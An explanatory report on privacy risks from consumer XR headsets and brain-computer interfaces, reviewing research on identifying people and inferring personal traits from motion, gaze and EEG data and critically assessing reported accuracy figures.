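# Privacy risks of neural and biometric data from consumer XR headsets and brain-computer interfaces

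## What headsets and brain-computer interfaces record, and who can get the data

Extended reality (XR) covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality, which replace what a person sees with a computer-generated scene or lay graphics over the real surroundings. A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and turns it into commands or readings. Companies now sell both to the general public, as headsets, glasses, headbands and headphones. Both depend on continuous measurement of the wearer's body. A headset has to track the head to keep a virtual room steady, and headphones sold as giving a focus score have to record some signal from the brain.

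The privacy problem arises because the signals a product needs to work also carry information it doesn't need, such as who the wearer is or whether the wearer is unwell. People who refuse the measurement usually have to give up the product, or at least the feature they bought it for. Some of these recordings are neural data, which comes from measuring nervous-system activity. Statutes differ on whether their definitions cover the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), the peripheral nervous system (the nerves linking them to the rest of the body), or both.

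Consumer neurotechnology companies now outnumber medical ones. Centre for Future Generations' *Brain-sensing wearables surge into regulatory grey zone, new analysis warns* counts 153 companies that make consumer devices and 118 that focus on medicine.

### The devices and their sensors

For the current M5 model of the Vision Pro, its high-end headset, Apple's specification lists four eye-tracking cameras, six outward-facing tracking cameras, a depth scanner, six microphones and four inertial measurement units (chips that register acceleration and rotation). The headset ships without controllers, and most of these sensors are there so that the wearer can control it with hands, eyes and voice, which the specification lists under "Input". As MacRumors' *Apple Vision Pro* explains, the wearer highlights an app by looking at it and opens it by tapping two fingers together, so gaze works like a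 mouse pointer.

LEDs inside the headset project invisible patterns of light onto each eye, and infrared cameras film the eyes to determine where they are looking, according to MacRumors (2023). The same hardware scans the iris to unlock the device. It can also capture the width of the pupil, which is visible in any sharp image of an eye but isn't needed to track gaze.

Headsets also use eye tracking for foveated rendering, which draws full detail only where the eye is looking to save computing power. This use may spread eye tracking further than pointing does. Meta's coming VR Glasses, which are not yet on sale, rely on foveated rendering, according to *Meta VR Glasses Officially Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300* (Heaney, 2026).

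Meta's Ray-Ban Display is the company's first consumer-ready pair of display glasses, according to *I've used Meta Ray-Ban Display for a year, and I like them* (Sutrich, 2026). In September, *Meta Ray-Ban Display finally coming to the UK and Europe* (Henderson, 2026) reported that sales would expand beyond the United States the following month. The wearer controls the glasses with a wristband, the Neural Band, which reads gestures by surface electromyography (sEMG) (*Meta Smartwatch Due September 23*, Tech Times, 2026). sEMG records muscles' electrical activity through the skin. When a person pinches two fingers, nerves activate muscles in the forearm, and electrodes at the wrist detect the small voltages those muscles produce.

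In August 2026 Meta extended the band from gestures to text. Ubergizmo's *Ray-Ban Display* (2026) covers the launch of "neural handwriting" in an early access programme, which Android Central's *Small gesture* also describes. If software can turn muscle activity at the wrist into written words, a recording of that activity is, by design, a record of what the wearer wrote.

The remaining products use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The amount of data they record varies considerably. *BrainPhone* (Mandal, Arisoy and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on such devices, describes three of them. The Emotiv Epoc X headset has 14 electrodes and records 128 samples a second, the Emotiv Insight has five electrodes, and the NeuroSky MindWave has a single electrode on the forehead.

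The newest device, the Neurable One, looks like an ordinary pair of headphones. It has 12 EEG sensors and gives feedback on focus and fatigue (White, 2026, *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift*). It costs $499 and opened for preorder in October 2026. Earlier Neurable models recorded only during sessions the user started. This one also takes passive readings whenever someone wears it (Pero, 2026, *Neurable’s Wireless Headphones Track How Close Your Brain Is to Burnout*). The battery lasts about 12 hours with EEG switched on, enough for a working day.

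Pero doubts that home EEG is accurate from moment to moment, partly because hair obscures the signal. That is a fair reason to distrust a focus score, but it is less reassuring about privacy, because recordings too noisy to measure concentration well can still differ reliably from one person to the next. Whether they do needs to be tested separately.

### From the scalp to a stored file

Neurable's headphones are a useful example because public accounts describe most of the path their signal takes. Currents in the cortex make the voltage at the scalp rise and fall slightly. On the MW75 Neuro, an earlier model that Neurable built with the audio company Master & Dynamic, dry fabric sensors in the ear pads pick up that voltage, according to Engadget's *Neurable's brainwave-tracking Master & Dynamic headphones*. The research version takes 500 samples a second on each of 12 channels and also records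 movement with an accelerometer and a gyroscope, according to iMotions' *Overview Neurable*. The raw EEG signal alone is therefore 6,000 numbers a second, or more than 21 million an hour.

The headphones send their data to a phone over Bluetooth. The phone's operating system handles the pairing and passes the stream to an app. Mandal and colleagues stress that this happens without the permission prompt required for microphone access. Software then computes a derived signal from the samples, such as a focus score. Engadget reports that the MW75 Neuro's analysis runs in the phone app. According to IT之家's *Neurable One头戴式耳机发布* (2026), the Neurable One's analysis runs in Neurable's cloud, where the company keeps data for up to 18 months unless the user asks for deletion. Two products from one company with the same number of EEG channels can therefore send the signal to different places, and a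 buyer could not tell where from the electrodes.

Cloud processing of this kind is common. The Centre for Future Generations says consumer brain wearables rely on cloud analytics, phone connections and apps.

Companies differ in what they do with data once it is in the cloud. Neurable's *Privacy Policy* (2024), which predates the new headphones, allows it to remove identifying details from users' data and share the result with third parties for business purposes. Neurable promises not to re-identify this data. It may also disclose personal information to service providers, such as hosting firms, and to anyone who acquires the company. Neurable One users can also export their EEG frequency band data as a spreadsheet file, which IT之家 suggests they might use for their own AI projects.

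Neurable also states that brain data never appears alongside details that would identify the user, and that it encrypts the data before storing it. These precautions are sensible but limited. Encryption in storage makes stolen data harder to read, but it does not restrict recipients who get readable data from the company. Keeping identifying details separate protects users only to the extent that the brain recordings do not themselves identify them.

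The difference between raw and derived signals matters most at this last stage. A focus score of 70 discards nearly everything in the samples behind it, while the samples can be reanalyzed with any method invented later. The Colorado Sun reported in 2025 that current devices gather fairly basic information, such as sleep states, but Colorado legislator Cathy Kipp worried about stored data, asking "what can you read from it five years from now"? Stored EEG is already being reused to train AI models, and Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* puts the amount of sleep-tracker data involved at tens of millions of hours.

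Some signals don't travel this far. Apple encrypts the Vision Pro's iris data and lets only the Secure Enclave, a walled-off processor, read it. Iris and gaze data come from the same cameras but can go to different places under different rules, so whether "the eye cameras" are private depends on which output is in question.

### Three attackers and three places to protect

*SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful guide to who can get such data. The title stands for "systematization of knowledge", security researchers' term for a structured review of a field. The review covers 134 papers on movement data in XR, including gaze data, and 100 of them appeared after August 2022.

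Their model assumes that an attacker does not have to break into anything, because other parties receive movement data through the normal running of the product. A company that acts within its own terms of service can therefore be an "attacker" in this sense.

A platform attacker controls the device or its operating system. It sees the data at full quality, before any software can alter it, and may also decide whether protective software runs. But the platform company is publicly known, so misusing the data exposes it to legal consequences and damage to its reputation.

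An app attacker receives live data later in the data pipeline. The attacker may be a developer who gets tracking data through the platform's app interface, or another user who records someone's avatar on screen and reconstructs that person's movements. Victims are unlikely to find out who did this. However, the data is poorer because a developer may get only some channels, and a recorded avatar may be in view briefly or from a bad angle.

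An attacker who comes later works from existing recordings in public research datasets, app logs or game leaderboards. One dataset, built from recordings that players uploaded themselves, covers 105,000 users. This kind of access may leave no trace. The attacker is limited to the data in the file, which may lack some sensors or have fewer samples per second than the original.

Ibragimov and colleagues did not review EEG, but their model fits it fairly well. Mandal and colleagues describe an app attack, in which a malicious "brain game" reads the headset's live stream, and a later attack, in which a dishonest cloud operator analyses archived streams. They also describe someone nearby capturing the headset's radio signal, which falls outside the model because it involves theft. With EEG products, one company also tends to hold several of the model's positions. Neurable makes the device, writes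 the app and keeps the archive, so it has all three kinds of access, though this implies nothing about its intent.

Protection can act at three points along the same route, and the point determines which attackers it can stop.

| Where protection acts | Example | Attackers it can stop | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sensing | Covering the eye-tracking sensors; changing one's gait with different shoes | Platform, app and later | Discomfort, effort and worse tracking for the user |
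| On the live stream | Altering movement data before apps or other users receive it | App attackers, and later attackers who hold only the altered data | The platform still has the original, and the alteration must not cause delay |
| On stored data | Adding noise to a dataset before its release | Later attackers only | Anyone with earlier access keeps the original |

A user who distrusts the headset maker can therefore use only the defences in the first row, which only 3 of the review's 50 papers on defences cover. These defences are close to useless for EEG. A person can cover an eye camera and still use the headset with a controller, but covering the electrodes on focus-tracking headphones stops the tracking, so they work only as ordinary headphones.

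### Identifying a person and inferring something about one

A recording can compromise the wearer's privacy in two ways. Re-identification means matching an unnamed recording to a known person, or to another recording of the same person. Attribute inference means predicting a trait or state of the wearer, such as age, illness or stress.

If someone plays a VR game under a false name, a re-identification attack might link that account to the player's work account. To do this, the attacker must already have a recording of the target to compare against. An inference attack might let the game's operator detect that the player is exhausted without learning who the player is. This requires recordings of other people, labeled with the state being inferred, such as whether each person was tired, but no data on the target beyond the live signal.

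Identifying a wearer and inferring their traits are technically similar attacks. Ibragimov and colleagues observe that an attacker can often use the same movement data and learning method for both, changing only the labels. For example, replacing each participant's number with "male" or "female" turns a program for recognising people into one for guessing gender. Testing a defence against one attack therefore gives little evidence of how well it works against the other. Blurring a recording enough to hide the wearer's identity may leave their age or health as easy to infer as before.

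Of the 62 papers in the review that carry out attacks, 49 study recognition. Eight study health and physiology, eight study demographic traits, seven study cognitive or emotional states, and three study behaviour, intentions and preferences. These counts add up to more than 62 because seven papers cover more than one risk. The attacks use head movement most often, in 40 papers, followed by signals from the hands and eyes, in 28 papers each, and facial movement, in one.

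Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that recognition attracts more attention because it bears directly on account security. Another reason is probably that identity labels are easier to get, since every experiment records which participant produced which file. To study stress, a researcher has to make people stressed and then confirm that they were, and it is hard to confirm.

Whatever the cause of the difference in counts, readers can be more confident that movement identifies people, which dozens of studies support, than that a headset can detect what its wearer feels. At least for movement and gaze, only seven papers support the second claim, which is too few to establish the danger or dismiss it.

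### How to judge an accuracy figure

Studies in this field report almost every finding as a percentage, which means very little on its own. To interpret it, a reader mainly needs to know the chance level, the size of the candidate set, and what the researchers held out of training.

The chance level is the accuracy that guessing would reach. It is 50% for two equally common answers and 10% for the ten digits. It is higher when the groups differ in size. If 90 of 100 wearers are healthy, a program that labels every wearer healthy scores 90% without detecting any illness.

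In identification, the accuracy expected from guessing depends on the size of the candidate set, the group of people the method must choose from. Ibragimov and colleagues note that 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss with two people, but far better than guessing with 55,000, where a guess would be right about 0.0018% of the time.

The number of candidates sets the baseline and also affects how hard the task is. Suppose a matching program ranks any given stranger above the right person once in 200 comparisons, independently each time. With 20 candidates, it must rank the right person above 19 strangers, which it does with probability 0.995^19, or about 91%. Its accuracy falls to 61% with 100 candidates and to less than 1% with 1,000. Real errors are not independent, since some people resemble many others and some resemble nobody, so the accuracy of real programs declines along a different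 curve. But accuracy among 20 people does not show how well a program would perform on a platform with millions of users. Studies seldom report how accuracy changes with the number of candidates, and Ibragimov and colleagues found only one paper in their collection that measured it.

A held-out test scores a program on data that its makers kept out of training. Its value as a safeguard depends on whether they kept out samples, sessions or people.

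In an invented example, four people wear an EEG headband for one minute each. Two rest and two do stressful mental arithmetic. Because the band fits every head a little differently, each person's signal settles at a different level, around 3 and 12 units for the two who rest and around 7 and 20 for the two who calculate. The researchers cut each recording into 60 one-second samples, shuffle all 240, train a program on 80% of them and test it on the rest.

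The program follows a crude rule of copying the label of the training sample with the closest level. It scores 100% because the training data contains dozens of samples from the same minute of the same person's recording as each test sample, all with the right label. When a fifth person puts on the band, the signal settles at 9. The nearest level in training is 7, so the program labels the person "stressed" sixty times in a row, whatever they are doing. Testing the program on people who were not in the training data would have shown that it had only learned how the band sat on four heads, because it would have scored near the chance level of 50%.

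A program that infers stress or age should be tested on people who were not in its training data. A program that re-identifies people needs earlier data from each person, so it should be tested on a new session, preferably on another day, after the wearer has taken the device off and put it back on. Otherwise the program may be recognising how the headset fitted in the earlier session rather than the wearer.

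BrainPhone, a published study, has the same flaw as the invented example. Mandal and colleagues recorded 20 people reading digits aloud while wearing the Emotiv Epoc X, and report that four of its electrodes were enough to classify the spoken digit with 87.85% accuracy, against a chance level of 10%. They took 119 successive samples from each of 2,000 spoken digits, then split the pooled 238,000 samples 80/20 at random instead of keeping each utterance whole. Practically every utterance therefore has samples in both sets, about 95 in training and 24 in the test. Successive samples are only 8 milliseconds apart, and the slower brain rhythms barely change in that time. The program can therefore score well by matching test samples to labelled training samples from the same utterance, without having learned the EEG pattern of any digit.

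The study's figure of about 95% for predicting the wearer's gender has a similar weakness. The training data included samples from each wearer, labelled with the correct gender, so a model could get the gender right just by recognising the wearer.

The attack may still work, but its true accuracy on a new utterance is unknown and could be anywhere from 10%, the chance level, to near the published figure. Mandal and colleagues did keep whole utterances separate between training and testing for a different task, telling speech from the pauses between words. The program reached 88.6% accuracy on that task, against a chance level of 50%, and this figure is much more trustworthy than the almost identical one for digits.

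## Identifying people from head and hand movement

Head and hand movement is the best-studied way to identify a headset's wearer, and also the hardest signal to withhold, since VR depends on it. Most VR systems track the position and orientation of the headset and a controller in each hand between 60 and 144 times a second. Each frame consists of 18 numbers and includes no face or voice data.

The headset's height above the floor is roughly the wearer's height, less a few centimetres for a slouch, and the controller's greatest distance from the headset is a fair proxy for arm length. Neither changes much from day to day. Movement habits also help identify the wearer, such as how early they start a swing or whether their head follows their hand. People mostly pick up these habits without noticing, so they would struggle to drop them.

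*Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of identifying people from their movement to 1977, when James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski showed viewers only the movement of eight markers on a walker's body. Viewers recognised their friends among six people 38% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. VR tracks three points instead of eight: the head and both hands. Nair and colleagues tested 55,541 people, while earlier VR experiments had involved between 16 and 511.

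### The Beat Saber study

In the rhythm game Beat Saber, players slice oncoming blocks in time to music with a virtual sword in each hand. Keen players install BeatLeader, an add-on that runs public leaderboards. It uploads a full recording of the player's movement with every score, so that others can check the score is genuine. Nair and colleagues obtained nearly 2.7 million of these recordings, made in over 40 countries on more than 20 types of device. The median player had uploaded 14, and the median recording lasted about three minutes.

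The unit of analysis is a single cut. For the second before the sword meets the block, the program takes the position and orientation of the head and both hands and summarises each coordinate by its minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. Each of the three tracked points has seven coordinates, three for position and four for orientation in the format used, which gives 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 features. The second after the cut supplies another 105. A further 22 features describe the cut in relation to the block, including the required angle, the speed of the sword, and how far the cut was from the block's centre and from the beat, bringing the total to 232.

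The program uses 22 features to describe what the game required of the player, because movement depends on the task. A fast downward swing does little to identify a player unless the program can compare it with the movements of others who faced the same demand. In a trial with 500 players, the program identified 96.6% of them from one second of movement per cut, 43.8% from the 22 features alone, and all 500 from the full set of 232 features.

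Nair and colleagues projected that scaling up from 500 to 55,541 people with a single classifier (a program that assigns each recording to one of a fixed list of people) would take nearly four terabytes of memory and more than a week of training. They built three layers of smaller classifiers instead.

For the first layer, Nair and colleagues split the players into ten groups of about 5,500 and trained a classifier on each group. All ten classifiers match a test recording to a player, although only one was trained on the correct player. That classifier usually assigns its match the highest probability. For the second layer, they reshuffled the players into ten new groups and trained ten more classifiers. A correct match tends to score well in both layers, while a false match that scores well in one often scores poorly in the other, so the program combines the two probabilities. For the third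 layer, they used separate recordings to find which players the first two layers confused, then trained extra classifiers to tell those players apart. Accuracy was 90.2% with one layer, 91.0% with two and 94.3% with all three.

Training used 150 cuts per player, or five minutes of movement. The test recordings came from different sessions, almost always on different days, so the study measured whether the program could recognize players in new sessions, as re-identification requires. With 50 cuts, or 100 seconds of movement, the program identified the correct player out of 55,541 in 94.33% of cases. Its accuracy was 73.20% with ten seconds of movement and 48.45% with a single two-second cut.

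Body size explains part of this result. The eight most useful features all reflect height or arm length, and together they supply about 12 bits of information, enough to separate roughly 4,000 people. Separating 55,541 people takes nearly 16 bits. Nair and colleagues attribute 22.9% of the whole model's performance to fixed body measurements, 73.9% to movement and 3.2% to the features of the cut. Body measurements may therefore be nearly enough to identify someone in a small group, but identification in a large group depends mostly on habits of movement.

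The program identified over 99.5% of experienced players, those with at least 100 recordings, and did noticeably worse on players with five or fewer. Nair and colleagues plausibly suggest that practice makes a player's movements more consistent. The program trained on five minutes of data per player, but frequent players' data could be drawn from more sessions, which probably helped too. *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024) found that short samples from several sessions identify people better than longer samples from fewer sessions.

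### Other weeks, other apps and unknown people

Miller and colleagues followed 183 participants in a course that met in VR once a week for eight weeks, mostly for group discussions and building activities rather than tasks with prescribed movements. When the program trained on part of each session and tested on another part of the same session, it identified 71.70% of people from five minutes of movement. When it trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two, it identified 49.18% from five minutes of movement and 77.60% from both of the last two sessions in full. All of these figures are far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, but the lower five-minute result in later weeks shows how much a same-day test can overstate a method's accuracy.

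Matches became less reliable as the time between recordings grew. The program ranked the right person above a randomly chosen other person 86.30% of the time after one week and 74.44% after seven weeks, compared with 50% by chance. Miller and colleagues apply this rate of decline to the much stronger Beat Saber results and estimate that accuracy among ten people would take over 40 weeks to fall to 90%. They rightly advise caution, since the estimate extends a seven-week trend in classroom talk to a different activity and a far longer period.

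Other evidence also suggests that identification accuracy declines slowly. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study in which accuracy fell from 86% to 71% over time. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment with gaps of up to 18 months that found no loss of accuracy over days but lower accuracy at seven months and beyond. A leaked movement recording therefore seems to stay useful for longer than a leaked password, which the owner can change, but not for as long as a fingerprint.

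Frizzo and colleagues tested eight kinds of model on 71 people playing Half-Life: Alyx, an adventure game in which players walk, shoot and solve puzzles as they like. The researchers trained the models to recognise players from one day's play and tested them on another day's, from different chapters. Accuracy rose with the length of the test recording. The models could still identify people from this freer movement, but the best results needed about ten minutes of play, compared with under two in Beat Saber.

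Recognising someone in an app where the attacker has never seen them is harder. An attacker would have to do this to link a person's gaming account to, say, their account in a virtual therapy group. Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025), in *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, recorded 49 people in five apps: two rhythm games, two shooters and a social conversation. Their model turns each stretch of movement into an embedding, a list of numbers, and learns to place embeddings from the same person close together. They trained and tuned it on 32 people and tested it on the other 17.

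| Reference recording and test recording | One short stretch of movement | Ten minutes of movement |
|---|---|---|
| From the same app | 83.1% | 100% |
| From different apps | 18.0% | 30.8% |

Guessing among 17 people would be right about 6% of the time. Over ten minutes, identification accuracy across apps ranged from 9.0% to 57.7%, depending on which apps were paired. The best result came from the two shooters, where people move in similar ways. Baldoni and colleagues (2025) got about 30% across two apps in *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications*, according to Schach and colleagues. Frizzo and colleagues misread a figure of 78.5% as accuracy across apps, but it comes from a test in which the reference recordings included the same app.

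The 18% figure could overstate or understate the real risk. It may be too high because everyone wore the same model of headset and played all five apps in one sitting, so it doesn't include any loss of accuracy over time. It may be too low because Schach and colleagues gave the model only changes in position and orientation, which discards the wearer's height. Researchers do this to stop a model from memorising where somebody stood. But height is about the only thing in the recording that stays the same whether a person is dancing or chatting, and among 17 people it would rule out many of the candidates. An attacker has no reason to discard it. Miller and colleagues and Frizzo and colleagues also left height out, so their figures may understate the risk too.

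In the journal version of their paper, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2026) call the current risk of identifying people across apps limited but expect it to grow rapidly as models improve. Their assessment seems fair, though the evidence is thin. The largest public collection, BOXRR-23, holds 4.7 million recordings from 105,852 people, but each person appears in only one app, either Beat Saber or the painting program Tilt Brush. The datasets that follow the same people through several apps contain dozens of people. Nobody can yet measure linking across apps on the scale of the Beat Saber study because no public dataset follows enough people from app to app, but a company that runs many apps under one login could collect the necessary recordings.

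Extra sensors might also close some of the gap. *BehaVR* (Jarin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used gaze and facial expression as well as body and hand movement. Ibragimov and colleagues note that attacks on several signals at once can outperform attacks on one.

A real attacker also encounters people who are not in the training data. The main Beat Saber test did not include this case, because every test player had been in training. In a separate test, Nair and colleagues mixed 555 known players with 555 new ones and used a program to classify each as known or new. It labeled 8.1% of the new players as known and 6.7% of the known players as new.

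However, adding a new target has become easier. A conventional classifier needs retraining for every person added. Rack and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning*, studied the embedding approach as a way to avoid this retraining. Once trained, the model can recognise a new person from a reference recording alone, as it did with the 17 test users of Schach and colleagues.

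### What movement gives away about a player

A companion study, *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Rack and colleagues, 2023), examined what Beat Saber recordings reveal about people besides their identity. In the study, 1,006 BeatLeader users answered about 50 questions on their background, health, habits, body measurements and equipment, and allowed the researchers to use their recordings.

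The researchers turned the answers into 50 two-way questions, such as "never married" against everything else. For each question, they trained a model on the opening seconds of players' recordings and tested it on players left out of the training data, with equal numbers in each group so that guessing would score 50%. They averaged the model's predictions over up to 100 recordings per player. In the final version of the paper, the models predicted 41 of the 50 traits from movement better than chance, 33 of them at the stricter threshold of p < 0.01.

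| Trait | Players in the comparison | Correct, per player |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 191 | 86.7% |
| Weight | 98 | 85.0% |
| Type of controller | 332 | 85.0% |
| Country | 333 | 81.7% |
| Age | 623 | 78.3% |
| Marital status | 814 | 73.3% |
| Ethnicity | 739 | 70.0% |
| Income | 767 | 68.8% |
| Substance use | 692 | 64.0% |
| Sex | 763 | 63.0% |
| Any mental disability | 830 | 63.0% |
| Any physical disability | 830 | 62.0% |
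| Political orientation | 331 | 58.0% |
| Has had COVID | 830 | 55.0% (not significant) |

The count of 41 is more impressive than most of the accuracies. A model that detects mental disability with 63% accuracy on a test where half the people have one would produce mostly false alarms in a population where few do. It would be useless for judging an individual, but it might still help an advertiser choose whom to target.

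The high scores also need qualifying. For height and most other measurements, the researchers left out people in the middle of the range, so the 86.7% for height measures how well the model tells tall players from short ones, which is easier than estimating anyone's height. Several of the 41 traits, including the type of controller and the computer's operating system, describe equipment rather than the person. The model may detect other traits indirectly. Nair and colleagues point out that it probably picks up marital status through age.

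The weakest results may be due to chance. The model correctly identified the political orientation of 58 of 100 test players, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.044. By a standard binomial calculation, guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. For some traits, the researchers also tested the same people more than once. The reaction-time result, for example, is based on 140 tests of a group of only 98 players, which makes it look more certain than it is.

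Such figures can change a lot between versions of a paper. In an earlier draft, Nair and colleagues tested each of 45 traits on 20 players. Accuracy for country rose from 50% in that draft to 81.7% in the final version, while accuracy for income fell from 85% to 68.8%. The size of the comparison groups also changed between versions, so noise may not explain all of the difference.

Movement appears to reveal body size well, age moderately well, and many other traits weakly. The researchers used one general-purpose model for all traits, without tuning it to each one, so a determined attacker could probably infer them more accurately.

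### Is movement like a fingerprint?

In the identification study, Nair and colleagues rank movement alongside face and fingerprint recognition. The comparison works in some ways. Movement can single out one person among tens of thousands, and people can't readily change it, though software can alter the recording before others receive it. Everyone in a multiplayer game also reveals their movement just by taking part, whereas a fingerprint has to be left on a surface.

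But Beat Saber is close to an ideal setting for the attack. Everyone who plays it performs the same few actions thousands of times, which makes their movements easy to compare. The players who upload their scores are also enthusiasts, with well-practised movements. The results of Schach and colleagues suggest that, unlike a fingerprint, much of a person's movement signature depends on what they are doing.

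Some of the 94.33% accuracy may come from differences in players' equipment. In the companion study, movement data often revealed which controllers a player used, and most players presumably wore the same headset in their training and test sessions. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that using one headset throughout can make identification easier. It is not known how accurate identification would be if players changed headsets.

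An attacker without a labelled recording of the target can show that two accounts belong to the same person but can't name that person. Anyone can download such recordings of BeatLeader users from their public profiles. For most other people, only the platform, the makers of apps they have used, or people who have met them in VR are likely to have one.

Population size is the biggest obstacle to identifying people from their movements. Suppose an attacker compares a recording of one person with 10 million accounts, using a program that wrongly matches two different people 0.1% of the time. The search would return about 10,000 strangers and, at best, one correct account, so picking an account from the results would be right about once in 10,000 tries.

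The Beat Saber program's error rate is below 0.1%. Miller and colleagues calculate that it ranks the right player above a randomly chosen other player at least 99.9975% of the time, an error rate of at most one in 40,000. Among 10 million players, up to 250 strangers would still rank ahead of the target on average. This estimate covers players of one game whose movements are already in the program's files. If the program were run on 10 million new players and wrongly accepted 8.1% of them, as in the test with unknown people, it would mistake 810,000 strangers for people in its files. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but would also miss more of the people the attacker wanted to find.

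Attackers seldom have to search everyone, though. An employer with VR training recordings of its 1,000 staff could use them to find out which employee is behind an anonymous avatar. At the same 0.1% false-match rate, it would expect about one false match, and that person's working hours or time zone might be enough to rule them out.

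## What eye movements reveal: interests, identity and typed passwords

Head and hand movements can identify a headset's wearer, but they show only roughly what the wearer is paying attention to. Eye tracking measures attention directly and also captures eye-movement habits that differ between people. On headsets where the wearer points by looking, it tracks their gaze to every key they select.

### From infrared light to a gaze direction

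A headset's infrared LEDs create small, bright reflections on the cornea, the eye's clear front surface. The middle of the cornea is nearly spherical and the LEDs and cameras are in known positions, so software can calculate where the eye is from the reflections. It then locates the pupil, which appears as a dark disc. The line through the centre of the eyeball and the centre of the pupil is the optical axis, the direction the eye points.

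A person's line of sight, or visual axis, differs from the eye's optical axis by a few degrees because the fovea, the small patch of the retina that gives sharp vision, sits slightly to one side of the optical axis. The difference varies from person to person. Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024) point out in *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* that current trackers cannot measure where the fovea is. A new wearer therefore has to look at a few dots in known places so that the software can work out a personal correction. An error of one degree moves the estimated point by about 1.7 centimetres on a surface a metre away.

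An eye tracker's output is a long list of gaze directions, each with a time attached. *GAZEploit* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for describing this data. A fixation is a period when the gaze rests on one area, and a saccade is the rapid jump between two fixations. Smooth pursuit is the slower movement of eyes following a moving object. The sequence of fixations and saccades is a scanpath. The scanpath of someone reading a menu would show which dishes they read, in what order, and which ones they went back to.

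### Interests and personal traits

That example works only if the attacker has the menu. A record that someone looked ten degrees to the left for two seconds reveals almost nothing about their interests without a record of what was there. *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023), a survey of research from 2012 to 2022, likewise notes that eye-tracking data exposes sensitive attributes when combined with information about what the person saw. A VR app always has this information because it drew the scene, but an attacker who later obtains only a file of gaze angles may not.

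The outward-facing cameras on augmented reality glasses can record what the wearer is looking at, which eye-movement data alone does not show. Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* that always-on glasses that record the scene are more likely to capture the wearer looking at something revealing in everyday life.

People stare at things they like, but also at things that are confusing, unpleasant, brightly lit or in the middle of their view, so one long fixation on a photograph is poor evidence of attraction. A consistent pattern over hundreds of images would be better evidence, and an app that chooses what to display can collect it.

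Bozkir and colleagues list traits that researchers have linked to eye movements, including health, body mass index, sexual preference, gender, stress, alertness, mental workload and the wearer's current activity. *What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?* gives a similar overview, drawn from many scientific fields. Such lists are useful for identifying what eye data might reveal, but they mix well-tested findings with isolated ones. Bozkir and colleagues cite two studies each for sexual preference and body mass index, without giving the number of participants or the accuracy.

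A real difference between groups can also be too small to classify individuals reliably. Suppose two groups differ in their average fixation time by half a standard deviation. A study with 64 people in each group would detect this difference about four times in five, but the best possible cutoff would put only about 60% of people in the right group, compared with 50% by guessing.

Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis (2026) note in *Through the looking glass* that the delay before a saccade and its top speed change with age. This makes it plausible to infer something about age from eye movements, but doesn't show how precise the inference could be. Bozkir and colleagues describe work by Fuhl and colleagues that deliberately kept expertise detectable in gaze data while hiding identity and gender. Health covers so many conditions that little can be generalized from a result for one of them to the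 rest.

The evidence that eye movements reveal gender is much stronger. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) tested EKYT and DeepEyedentification, two models built to recognise people by their gaze. They trained simple classifiers to predict gender from the models' embeddings. The last column below gives the score for always naming the larger group, calculated from the numbers of men and women.

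| Recordings | People | From EKYT | From DeepEyedentification | Always naming the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GazeBase (laboratory tracker) | 322 | 77.8% | 57.6% | 53% |
| GazeBaseVR (headset) | 407 | 65.5% | 61.8% | 53% |
| VR Privacy (headset) | 96 | 65.8% | 56.9% | 57% |

Khan and colleagues compare every score with 50%, which makes the last one look like a weak leak when it isn't a leak. They also report only the best of four classifiers for each test, which slightly inflates the scores. Even so, EKYT's embeddings beat the baseline on all three sets, and Bozkir and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also detected gender from eye movements. Gender has therefore been detected this way in several groups of people.

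The gender leak is also modest. The 77.8% score comes from GazeBase, which was recorded with a laboratory tracker at 1,000 samples a second, according to *Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking for continuous authentication in virtual reality* (2025). On headset data, the best score is about two in three, close to the 63% that Nair and colleagues got when inferring sex from Beat Saber movements. The source of the leak may be more troubling than its size, because a company that stores gaze embeddings only to log people in would also be storing some information about their gender.

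Bozkir and colleagues also surveyed 525 people in the United States and 525 in Germany. Respondents were less comfortable with inferences about sexual preference and identity than with inferences about alertness or stress. People's discomfort with an inference is a poor indicator of whether it can be made reliably, since the evidence is thin for sexual preference but much stronger for identity.

### Recognising a person by their gaze

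Lohr and colleagues ran by far the largest test of gaze as a biometric. Meta supplied the recordings, which cover 9,202 people and were made at 72 samples a second on a headset with eye tracking as good as the Meta Quest Pro's. They kept 2,455 people out of training and tested the model on them.

The participants watched a dot jump around the display. The model turns each five-second segment of eye movement into an embedding of 128 numbers, then averages the embeddings over the whole recording. If the averages from two recordings are similar enough, the program accepts them as coming from the same person.

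A stricter threshold for "similar enough" accepts fewer strangers but rejects the right wearer more often. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. Lohr and colleagues also report results at a much stricter threshold, which accepts one stranger in 50,000.

| What the model received | Recording length | Equal error rate | Right wearer rejected at the strict setting |
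|---|---|---|---|
| Visual and optical axes | 20 seconds | 0.04% | 4.1% |
| Visual and optical axes | 5 seconds | 0.18% | 41.9% |
| Visual axis only | 20 seconds | 2.99% | 76.7% |
| Visual axis only | 5 seconds | 10.86% | 96.5% |

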